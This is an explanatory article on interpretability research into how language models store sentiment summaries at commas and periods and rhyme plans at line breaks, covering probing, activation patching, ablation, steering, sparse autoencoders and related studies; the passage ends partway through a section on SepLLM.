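# Summaries at punctuation and plans at line breaks in language models

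## What does it mean for a model to store something at a comma or a line break?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues, one small unit at a time. For every unit, the network computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of the information about a word is in the numbers computed at that word, but several studies have also found information at units that mean almost nothing on their own. For example, the numbers at a comma can represent whether the clause before it was happy or unhappy, and those at a line break in a poem can represent the rhyme word of a line that the model has not started writing.

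Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) reported the comma finding in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave models short stories that begin "John hates parties," then introduce a second person with different tastes and an invitation to a gala, and end with "John feels very". A model that has kept track of John's tastes should continue with "nervous" rather than "excited". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported the line-break finding in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. Claude's second line ended in "rabbit", and the researchers traced part of that choice to the line break.

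### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. The models discussed here are transformers, in which each token has a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that successive layers update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for that token, and each layer adds its output to it, so information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. In Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the vector has 5,376 numbers and there are 62 layers, according to *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026). Saying that a model stores John's dislike of parties at the comma means that the comma's residual stream, at some layer, differs systematically between stories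 where John hates parties and stories where he loves them.

Transformers have two kinds of layer. MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") process each token's vector separately. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head performs three steps:

v_j = W_V x_j

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

output at token i = W_O r_i

Here x_j is the residual stream at token j, W_V and W_O are matrices learned in training, and A_ij is the attention weight, which is token j's share of what token i receives. When researchers write that a later token "reads" the comma, they mean this arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues stress that A, which sets how much each token contributes, is separate from W_V and W_O, which set what information is carried over. Heavy attention to a comma therefore doesn't prove that much information comes from it.

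Language models use causal attention, which means A_ij is zero whenever token j comes after token i. In the story about John, the comma after "parties" can receive information from "John", "hates" and "parties", but not from the later text about the gala. The final "very" can receive information both from the comma and directly from "hates". In the couplet, the line break can draw on the whole first line, and every token of the second line can draw on the line break.

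### One vector, three jobs

The model uses the vector at the comma to predict the next token, perhaps "and". Later tokens can also read this vector, so it may record earlier text (a summary) or prepare later text (a plan). The same vector has room for all of this. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream can keep different information in different subspaces, and they believe that some of it is often stored for use at tokens other than the present one.

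When the model processes the line break after "grab it," it has not yet produced the word "rabbit," so it must compute anything the vector holds about rabbits from the carrot, the grabbing and the sound of the last words. Summaries and plans are both computed from this earlier text, but they differ in content and use. A summary might record the sound that ended the line, while a plan concerns a word still to come, such as "rabbit" at the end of the next line. The two are easy to confuse because the sound alone narrows the candidates to a handful of words. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition on use by defining implicit planning as selecting the next token in preparation for a predicted later one. A vector from which one can guess "rabbit" does not meet that condition if that information has no effect on the words in between.

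A model trained only to predict the next token can still learn to prepare for later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) explains how. Training adds up the prediction errors at all positions, and an error late in the text depends, through attention, on the vectors at earlier positions. Training therefore adjusts the early computations partly to improve later predictions. The paper calls the result *pre-caching*: the model computes something at one position that is not useful until later. The paper's alternative explanation for apparent preparation is *breadcrumbs*, where the features that best predict the next token happen to be the ones that help later too.

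To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers trained "myopic" models by blocking the training signal from later errors to earlier positions. On an artificial task that rewards advance computation, ordinary models came close to zero error, while myopic ones did little better than a model that always outputs zero. On ordinary language, small models of the GPT-2 class showed much less pre-caching, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. However, pre-caching became more important as model size grew, and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

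Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another route, *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one token will also appear at tokens where it doesn't help. They also trained myopic models, tiny ones on children's stories, and these had a clearly higher loss, 3.29 against 2.53 for ordinary training. But in Gemma 2, a larger model from Google, the features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than the features that mattered most for the immediate next token. Rofin and colleagues read this as strong evidence that looking ahead comes from breadcrumbs and not from implicit planning. That seems fair for general text, but it leaves open what happens in a couplet, where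 the form requires a particular word at a particular place. It does mean that a line break could hold information about later text that is of no use to the model.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the vectors it computes) that researchers take to stand for one property or concept. If u is a unit vector in that direction and h is the residual stream vector at some token, the dot product h·u gives the feature's strength at that token. Tigges and colleagues obtained a sentiment direction in several ways. The simplest was to average the vectors at positive adjectives and subtract the average at negative ones. Projecting the comma's vector onto that direction gives a sentiment score for the comma.

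This works when one knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told. It takes in an activation vector x and rewrites it in two steps, in the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026):

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns x into a much longer list f(x) of feature strengths, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds the results up to an approximation x̂ of the original. The b terms are constant offsets. One common training objective, as given in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), is

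L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖W_dec,i‖

The left term penalises poor reconstruction. The right term, weighted by λ, penalises active features, so training pushes most entries of f(x) to zero. Ideally, the vector at the line break after "grab it," would split into a few features with plain meanings, such as one for the end of a line, one for the sound and one for "rabbit". The formula has no separate input for which token x came from, so the same dictionary of features applies to words, commas and line breaks.

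A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but not how the model computed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method based on the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the computation of the MLP layers. Each of the transcoder's features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If researchers freeze the attention weights at their values on a given prompt, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. They can then draw a graph of these effects that runs, for instance, from features on "it" through rhyme features to "rabbit" features on the line break.

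The imitation is rough. For an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder matched the original's next token on only 50% of a diverse set of prompts. It also leaves attention unexplained, so the graph can show that information passed from "it" to the line break but not why an attention head attended to that word. Few outsiders can apply the method to large models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released sparse autoencoders for all layers of five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter versions.

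### Four ways to test a position

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. For the couplet, it would take the vector h at the line break and return softmax(Wh + b), a probability for each possible rhyme word. It would succeed if it gave "rabbit" a high probability. Ma and Rui trained such probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. They caution that if heads at the line break attend strongly to the last word of the first line, the vector there will contain the rhyme whether or not any later computation uses it.

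**Activation patching** tests whether the vector at a comma influences the model's answer. It uses two prompts of equal length, one in which John hates parties and one in which he loves them. The experimenter runs the model on the "hates" prompt and saves the vector at the comma, then runs it on the "loves" prompt, replaces the comma's vector with the saved one, and lets the later layers continue. The usual measure is the difference between the logits (the raw scores before conversion to probabilities) of "excited" and "nervous". If the model now leans towards "nervous", even though the prompt still contains "loves", the vector at the comma influences the answer. Tigges and colleagues ran a version of this test on the stories and found that swapping only the vectors at the commas had about as much effect as swapping those at the phrases before them. They kept the attention weights fixed,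 because the model could otherwise have stopped attending to the commas.

**Ablation of one direction.** Patching replaces the whole vector, including things that have nothing to do with sentiment. A narrower test removes a single component. For a direction u of length one,

h' = h − (h·u)u

If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h·u = 3 and h' = (0, 4), so the component along u is removed and the rest is unchanged. Doing this at the comma after "parties", with u as the sentiment direction, removes the sentiment component but should preserve other information, such as the fact that the clause was about parties. The next step is to check whether the model still prefers "nervous". Zero along u is not always neutral, because ordinary commas may have a different average value. An alternative is mean-ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a dataset.

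**Steering** adds a direction to the vector: h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. To steer the couplet towards a different rhyme, we can use Ma and Rui's method and set v to the average vector at the line break over prompts with the desired rhyme, minus the average over prompts with the current one. Lindsey and colleagues used transcoder features instead. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted "green", which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. A large α can produce vectors that never occur in the model's normal use, which is why Tigges and colleagues say they are wary of steering.

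### Decodable here, used from here

Probing shows that information can be decoded at a position, while the other three methods test whether the model uses it from there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this distinction to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and to "amnesic probing" in 2021. Amnesic probing removed the information that a probe had found, and the damage to the model's performance often had little relation to the probe's accuracy. Ma and Rui define both properties for rhymes. A position and layer hold a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. They form a *causally active planning site* if replacing the vector there with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme.

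A probe can read information from a position that doesn't affect the model's answer, and a position can affect the answer even when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows both cases in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same tokens flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

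The tests of use also have gaps. If removing sentiment from the comma leaves the answer about John unchanged, the comma may have played no part, or the final tokens may have drawn the sentiment directly from "hates" instead. If inserting a foreign vector at the line break changes the rhyme, this shows that the later computation *can* respond to information there, but Ma and Rui concede that the information might have influence only when researchers insert it artificially. The case for use is strongest when patching or steering changes the output in the expected direction and ablating the model's own information also impairs it.

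### Where exactly is the newline?

All of these tests need an exact position, and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, do not agree on one. In an appendix Ma and Rui show how three model families divide the end of a line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright,":

| Model family | Tokens at the end of the line | Distance from the last word to the newline token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | "fright", then comma and line break as one token | 1 |
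| Llama-3 | "fright", then comma and line break as one token | 1 |
| Gemma-3 | "fright", comma, line break | 2 |

"The newline position" therefore means different things in different model families. In Gemma-3 it is only a line break, and the comma before it has its own vector, which could hold a summary of the first line while the line break holds something else. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 a single vector serves as both the comma and the line break, so a rhyme found there might belong to the kind of record stored at commas or to preparation for the next line. A comparison across families has to match positions by their role in the text, because the token just before the newline token is the rhyme word in Qwen3 and Llama-3 but a comma in Gemma-3.

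## How do language models store sentiment at commas and periods?

Most of the evidence for sentiment at punctuation comes from the study that used the stories about John and his parties. Tigges and colleagues released it in 2023, with experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models, at sizes of up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) is a revised version that repeats parts of the work on models of up to 7 billion parameters from other developers. The researchers named their main finding the *summarization motif*: a model gathers sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, periods and certain nouns, and its later computation depends on the sentiment stored there. BERT, an earlier language model, has a special token designed to represent the whole input, but GPT-2 and Pythia were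 not designed to use commas this way.

Causal attention makes punctuation a convenient place for a summary. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the period is the earliest position where information about the whole sentence is available. The comma after "John hates parties" has the same advantage for that clause. The comma is also its own token in these prompts, so the problem of commas merging with line breaks does not arise.

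### The sentiment direction

Finding sentiment at a comma requires a way to measure sentiment in any vector. Tigges and colleagues derived their measure from artificial movie reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". A model should continue this review with a word like "great", or with a word like "terrible" if the adjective and verb are negative. They collected the residual stream vectors at the adjectives and looked for the direction that best separates the vectors of positive adjectives from those of negative ones.

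They tried several methods besides subtracting averages. K-means clustering splits the vectors into two groups without seeing any labels, and the direction runs from one group's centre to the other's. Logistic regression trains a probe and uses its weights. *Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, relies on the model's behaviour instead. It takes a positive and a negative review and swaps only the component along a candidate direction u:

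h_neg' = h_neg − (h_neg·u)u + (h_pos·u)u

It then adjusts u until this swap moves the model's answer as far as possible towards the opposite sentiment.

In Pythia-2.8b, k-means clustering, regression and averaging gave nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 95% or more (100% means identical, 0% means perpendicular). The DAS direction had a similarity of 82% to 86% with these directions, while random directions had less than 2%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods all approximate one direction. That conclusion fits Pythia well but other models less well. The similarity between the DAS and k-means directions was 55% in Gemma-2B and 29.5% in StableLM-3B.

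The direction also tracks sentiment outside the artificial reviews. GPT-4 labeled the tokens with the most extreme 0.1% of scores in a large sample of web text, and its labels matched the scores in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the method. In the sentence "You never fail", the score of "fail" starts out negative in GPT-2 small and becomes positive after a few layers. The same reversal occurred in most of 27 similar examples. This matters for summaries because a comma that stored only the words' ordinary sentiment would often misrepresent the clause.

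Changing the component along this direction also changes the model's answers. The researchers paired positive and negative phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence movie reviews with human labels. Swapping the DAS component between paired phrases in a single layer of Pythia-1.4b reversed the answer for 53.5% of 460 pairs, compared with 14.8% for the k-means direction and 0.6% for a random one. The researchers also tested Pythia-2.8b on longer reviews from the Internet Movie Database, selected so that accuracy started at 100%. Removing the DAS component at every token and layer lowered accuracy to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

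The gap between DAS and k-means may be misleading, because DAS searches for the direction that changes the answer most and may find one that pushes the model into states it would not normally reach. Tigges and colleagues acknowledged this risk and used the simpler methods as a check. They also fitted the direction at adjectives, so using it at commas assumes that it means the same thing there.

### GPT-2 small: a summary at the word "movie"

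The motif first appeared in the *circuit* that GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, uses to complete the artificial movie reviews. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of the network's performance on a particular task. In this one, some attention heads at the final token "is" read the adjective and the verb directly, while others read them indirectly, through the second "movie", in "This movie is".

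To trace the detour, the researchers used *path patching*, which replaces only the information that one component sends to another and leaves the rest of the network as it was. They started from the output and worked backwards. Four heads had the largest direct effect on the answer, each damaging the logit difference by at least 5%. Two of these, 8.5 and 9.2 (the fifth head of layer 8 and the second of layer 9, in their numbering), attended to the second "movie". The researchers then asked which earlier heads supply the information that 8.5 and 9.2 read there. They found 7.1 and 7.5, which attend from "movie" back to the adjective and the verb. Patching their output along this route shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%. A lower threshold added three more heads, for a total of nine:

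| What the heads do | Heads |
|---|---|
| Copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie" | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 |
| Read the second "movie" from the final token | 8.5, 9.10 |
| Read both the second "movie" and the adjective | 9.2 |
| Read the adjective and verb directly | 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 |

The order of the layers fits this account, since the heads that write to "movie" come before those that read from it. Patching the whole circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of the answers. Restricting the patch to the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%, so that direction carries much, but not all, of the information the circuit uses.

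In GPT-2 small, attention output was important only at the second "movie", even though the prompt also contains a comma, a period and a line break between the sentiment words and the final token. This result shows that a model can store sentiment at a neutral token and read it from there, but it provides no evidence that commas are special. The effects of 7% and 4% are modest, and three of the nine heads don't use the summary.

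### Pythia-2.8b: a summary at the comma

The party stories are harder. In one, Carl "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", Jack loves them, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The overall sentiment doesn't help, because the positive and negative clauses balance. The model has to keep the two preferences separate and retrieve the one that belongs to the person in the last sentence. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model in the study that could do this.

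The researchers again worked backwards from the answer. The five heads with the largest effect at the final "very" attended most strongly to the two tokens before it, the repeated name "Jack" and the verb "feels". From those two tokens, attention went mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". The sentiment thus travels from the clause to its comma, then to "Jack" and "feels", and then to "very".

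Some heads take part in more than one stage. Heads 14.4, 20.10 and 12.2 attend from the repeated name and the verb to the comma, and from "very" to the name and the verb. Head 12.17 takes part only in the first of these stages. Head 17.19 attends little to commas but does attend to the periods that end the sentences about each person's preference. The repeated name is also a summary position in this circuit, so the comma is only one of the intermediate positions.

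Path patching supports this reading of the attention patterns. For the two most important heads that write to the name and the verb, changing the information from the comma positions did the most damage. In 2023 the researchers wrote that these heads relied "partially" on the comma. They changed this to "primarily" in the published version, which describes the same measurement.

Tigges and colleagues found that some attention heads responded mainly when they patched the phrases, others mainly when they patched the commas, and one strongly to both. They suggest that models may develop specific mechanisms for reading summaries, instead of attending to any token with a strong sentiment. The first stage, in which heads write sentiment to the comma, remains the least clear. The researchers looked for these heads but did not fully work out that part of the circuit.

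### How much of the effect passes through punctuation?

The researchers measured how much the punctuation contributes by patching between pairs of stories in which every preference is reversed. At chosen tokens, they replaced one story's value vectors (the v_j that attention carries to later tokens) with the other's and left the attention weights unchanged.

If the attention weights weren't frozen, changing the value at the comma would alter the residual stream at later tokens, and those tokens might attend to other positions in the following layers. The experiment could then show a small effect even if the comma normally contributes a lot.

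Replacing all the value vectors changed the logit difference by −75%. Replacing only those in the phrases before the commas, with the punctuation held at its old values, changed it by −38%, and replacing only those at the punctuation changed it by −37%. The 2023 version describes this last test as covering only commas, but the published version specifies that it covered the two commas and the two periods. The two partial effects add up to the total, and the researchers conclude that half of the phrases' effect on the answer passes through the summaries.

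Freezing attention also limits what the number means. It measures how much information at punctuation can change the answer when attention patterns are held fixed, which they are not in an ordinary run, so it leaves out any effect the comma has on where later heads attend. The stories all follow a single template, and the researchers used only the first 16 when computation was limited.

The published version repeats the experiment in six other models. The last column of this table divides the effect of punctuation by the total effect:

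| Model | Everything replaced | Phrases only | Commas and periods only | Punctuation as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

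Punctuation matters in all seven models, but its share ranges from a quarter to almost two thirds. The figure of half is for Pythia-2.8b. The share doesn't reliably grow with model size. It rises from the smaller to the larger Gemma model, but falls in Qwen and, slightly, in Pythia.

The two partial effects add up to the total only in Pythia-2.8b. In the other six models they sum to less than the total, and in Qwen-7b they leave more than half of it unexplained. Part of the remainder may pass through tokens outside the two groups, such as "joins them whenever possible", or the two replacements may reinforce each other when made together. The published figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

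### Longer distances

If later tokens can read "hates" directly, why would a model use the punctuation at all? One possible reason is distance. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Pythia-2.8b by adding irrelevant text after each preference. After "John loves parties.", for example, the story might continue with "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere". They compared the effect of patching the periods that end the preference sentences with the effect of patching the phrases before those periods:

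| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of periods divided by effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The periods had less than a third of the phrases' effect when no text was added, but 15% more effect than the phrases when 22 tokens were added. The researchers suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts, and they call these results a first step.

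The trend is regular, but the ratio could rise either because the model draws more on the period or because it draws less on the distant phrase while its use of the period stays the same. The trend therefore shows greater relative reliance on the summary, but not necessarily greater use of it. The experiment also stops at 22 tokens, roughly one long sentence, so it provides little evidence about documents many pages long.

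The starting value of 0.29 is well below the result for the original stories, where punctuation and phrases had almost equal effects. Sentences in those stories have a comma in the middle and a second clause after it, while those in the distance test have one short clause and a period. How much a model relies on punctuation seems to depend on sentence structure, even when the meaning is similar.

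### Real movie reviews

Artificial stories have commas exactly where a summary would be useful, so the stronger test uses ordinary reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where commas can appear anywhere. The researchers added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and checked whether Pythia-2.8b gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only reviews that contained at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, so the starting accuracy is 100%.

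They then removed sentiment by mean-ablation along the DAS direction u:

h' = h − (h·u)u + m u

Here m is the average of h·u over the dataset, so each vector keeps an ordinary amount of the component but loses what distinguishes this review from others. The results were as follows:

| What the researchers ablated | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at all tokens | −71% | 62% |
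| Random directions at all tokens | less than 1% | above 99% |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Whole residual stream at commas only | −17% | 81% |

The abstract of the 2023 version gives the results as 76% and 36%. Both figures are shares of the accuracy above chance, which is 50 points here because guessing would be right half the time:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 38/50 = 76%

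(100 − 82) / (100 − 50) = 18/50 = 36%

The abstract describes the 36% as "nearly half" of the 76%, which is accurate, since the commas account for 18 of the 38 lost points (47%). By logit difference, though, they account for only 18 of 71 points, or about a quarter.

The two measures differ because accuracy counts only the answers that flip. Suppose that eight of ten reviews have a logit difference of 5 in favour of the right answer, and two have a difference of 0.5. Subtracting 1 from all of them makes two answers wrong, and so does subtracting 4, although that intervention is four times as strong. Accuracy can therefore make a weak ablation look almost as damaging as a strong one. Removing the sentiment at the commas alone causes about half of the lost classifications, but a quarter is the better estimate of how much of the sentiment signal passes through the commas.

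The researchers used only reviews that contain commas and that the model already got right, so any disturbance could only lower accuracy. The control with random directions is therefore essential for telling whether the drop came from general damage. Random directions caused almost no drop, which rules out that explanation. The percentages still apply only to reviews of this kind.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the entire vector at each comma with the average comma vector for that layer, which removes everything specific to the review. This did hardly any more damage than removing the sentiment component alone, so for this task, nearly all the information the model uses from the commas seems to lie along one direction. The result also eases the worry about DAS, because replacing the whole vector does not depend on any fitted direction.

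The review test also avoids the objection about frozen attention, since the researchers describe no freezing in it. The model could attend to other tokens when sentiment was removed from the commas, yet accuracy still fell by 18 points. If the model did compensate this way, the test may understate how much it normally relies on the commas.

These results don't compare commas with other neutral tokens. Any token after a sentiment word can receive sentiment through attention, including "the" and "of". Ablating the direction at an equal number of such words would show whether the model relies more on commas. The review test shows only that the model uses sentiment at commas. The attention patterns in the party stories do suggest that it relies on commas more than on other neutral tokens, but only on that template.

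Tigges and colleagues call the summaries a *partial* information bottleneck. After the ablation at commas, the model still classified 82% of the reviews correctly, so later tokens can evidently get much of the sentiment from the original words or from other positions.

### Newer models

The original team replicated its experiments on Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, but only with the party stories. Later research by others supports the sentiment direction more than its storage at commas. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed a similar positive–negative direction from three models of the Llama and Qwen families, including Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on sentiment fell by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions of matching size had almost no effect. But the paper removed the direction at every token and every layer, as in the ablation that took Pythia from 100% to 62%, so its results cannot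 show how much of the loss came from punctuation.

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained probes on Llama models and found that positive and negative sentiment was most clearly represented in the middle layers. Probes that combined the maximum, minimum and mean over all the tokens did better than probes that used only the last token. This fits a partial bottleneck, in which no single position holds all the sentiment, but it shows only what a probe can decode.

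Researchers have also begun to study punctuation as a store of more than sentiment. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* analyses the vector at a period as an encoding of the entire sentence, citing Tigges and colleagues as one reason for doing so. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can answer questions from punctuation tokens alone.

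## Do punctuation marks hold other information, or do they only attract attention?

Sentiment is easy to look for at a comma because a single number can represent it. Researchers have also looked for more complicated information at punctuation marks and found at least some of each kind: whether a statement is true, what follows from a set of rules, and which words came earlier in the text. But models also attend heavily to certain punctuation marks for reasons unrelated to the text's content. Removing these marks can make a model perform worse even if they store nothing about what came before, so researchers have to rule out this explanation before concluding that a period stores information.

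### Truth at the end of a statement

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models a prompt with two statements labeled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabeled third: "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The correct answer is "FALSE", but it becomes "TRUE" if "Toronto" replaces "Chicago". Marks and Tegmark patched the residual stream from the Toronto version into a run on the Chicago version, one token and layer at a time.

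As expected, patching had a large effect at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. It also had a large effect at the end of the statement, at "Canada" and the period after it. Both versions have the same tokens there, so the vectors can differ only because attention has brought in information from the city's name.

This does not yet show that the model stores truth at the period. A period that merely held a copy of "Toronto" would give the same result, because later tokens could work out the answer from it. Marks and Tegmark therefore tried steering. They subtracted the average vector of false statements from the average vector of true ones and added the difference at the end of new false statements. They measured the result as

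effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Suppose D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the value for false statements to 0.42. The effect is then 1.02/1.2 = 0.85, and an effect of 1 would mean that the model treats false statements just like true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations had an effect of 0.85 on false statements about Spanish words. Subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97. A copy of a city's name could not do this.

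The researchers steered the last word of the statement together with the period, so these numbers don't isolate the period's contribution. The direction may also represent something besides truth. A direction derived from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token still had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, so the model may partly be responding to how plausible a statement sounds. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models held information about the whole statement at the period, but the 70-billion-parameter model did so for statements about cities and not for those about Spanish words.

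### Answering questions from punctuation alone

*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* uses a harder task, the logic puzzles in the RuleTaker dataset. A typical puzzle is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the possible answers are True, False and Unknown. The researchers fine-tuned three models on these puzzles: GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. All three were at least 93% accurate.

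The researchers then zeroed vectors at one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. They called punctuation *necessary* at a layer if accuracy fell sharply when they zeroed the vectors at the periods and question marks, and *sufficient* if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed the vectors at all other tokens.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is sufficient | Layers where it is both necessary and sufficient |
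|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (layers 0 to 11) | 7 to 11 | five layers |
| DeepSeek | first and last | first |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

GPT-2 could still answer correctly with almost every vector in a late layer removed, as long as those at the periods and the question mark remained. DeepSeek and Gemma depended much less on punctuation.

The result for GPT-2 is less surprising given that the question mark comes at the end of these puzzles, and a transformer normally computes its answer from the last token. The information needed for the answer must reach that token by the final layers, whether the token is a question mark or a noun. When the researchers tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was indeed sufficient in layers 7 to 11.

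The periods alone were sufficient in layer 7, which is better evidence of storage. The question mark's vector was zero in that test, so the later layers must have got the answer from the periods. The researchers suggest that information moves from the periods to the question mark around this layer.

### How much earlier text can researchers recover from a token?

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, did not look for any particular kind of information. They asked how well one can reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. Their method collects that token's vectors from all layers and combines them into one vector e_i with a small trained network. It then gives e_i to a second copy of the language model, which the researchers trained to write out the words that came before. The score for token i is

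C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

A low score means the second model assigns a high probability to the true earlier words, so the token's vectors contain a lot of context. On passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest models may use punctuation and determiners to collect the meaning of a passage.

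The score has the weakness of any probe, since the second model may recover information that the first never uses from that position. There is also a simpler reason why a word like "the" contains so much context. The model has to predict the next noun, and "the" gives almost no clue to it, so the prediction must come from the earlier text. Context would therefore collect at "the" even if no later token attended to it.

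To find out whether the minor tokens matter, the researchers deleted them from the text of two tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text. "Stopwords" here are common function words such as "the" and "and". The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MMLU: original | No punctuation | No stopwords | BABILong: original | No punctuation | No stopwords |
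|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 33.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 36.5 | 38.8 | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 32.6 |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by about 1 point on MMLU and 3 to 5 points on BABILong. Deleting stopwords usually lowered them more, and deleting both lowered them by 4 to 8 points on MMLU and 4 to 10 on BABILong. The larger loss from deleting punctuation in long texts would fit the finding that Pythia relies relatively more on periods as the distance grows, but it could also occur because 4,000 tokens without a period are hard to read.

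Other results from the same experiment make it hard to attribute the losses to stored context. Determiners had scores as low as those of punctuation, yet deleting the articles "a", "an" and "the" lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.5 points and barely changed Llama-3-8B's result on BABILong (38.8% before, 38.9% after). The researchers also asked GPT-4o to delete only the stopwords and punctuation that the meaning did not require. Qwen scored 30.8% on BABILong after this selective deletion, compared with 32.2% after every stopword and punctuation mark was deleted. If each deleted token removed some stored context, we would expect deleting fewer tokens to do less harm. The difference may be random variation, but the paper gives no error bars and does not test deleting the same number of random words.

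### Keeping mainly the separators in memory

Deleting a comma from the text prevents the model from computing a vector there. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead kept the punctuation and removed the model's access to most of the other tokens, to save memory. When a model generates text, it stores two vectors for every earlier token at each layer, the value v_j and a key that helps determine the attention weight A_ij. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text.

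SepLLM restricts each token's attention to the first few tokens of the text, the most recent ones, and every separator in between. The separators include commas, periods, question marks, semicolons and line breaks. The researchers applied this restriction to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training and tested it on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared it with StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and the most recent tokens, and with a variant that keeps every fourth token in place of the separators:

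| What the model can attend to | GSM8K: cache used | GSM8K: accuracy | MMLU: cache used | MMLU: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% |
| First tokens, separators, last 256 tokens | 47.4% | 77.2% | 44.6% | 64.7% |
| First tokens, last 380 tokens (StreamingLLM) | 47.5% | about 71% | 52.5% | 63.4% |
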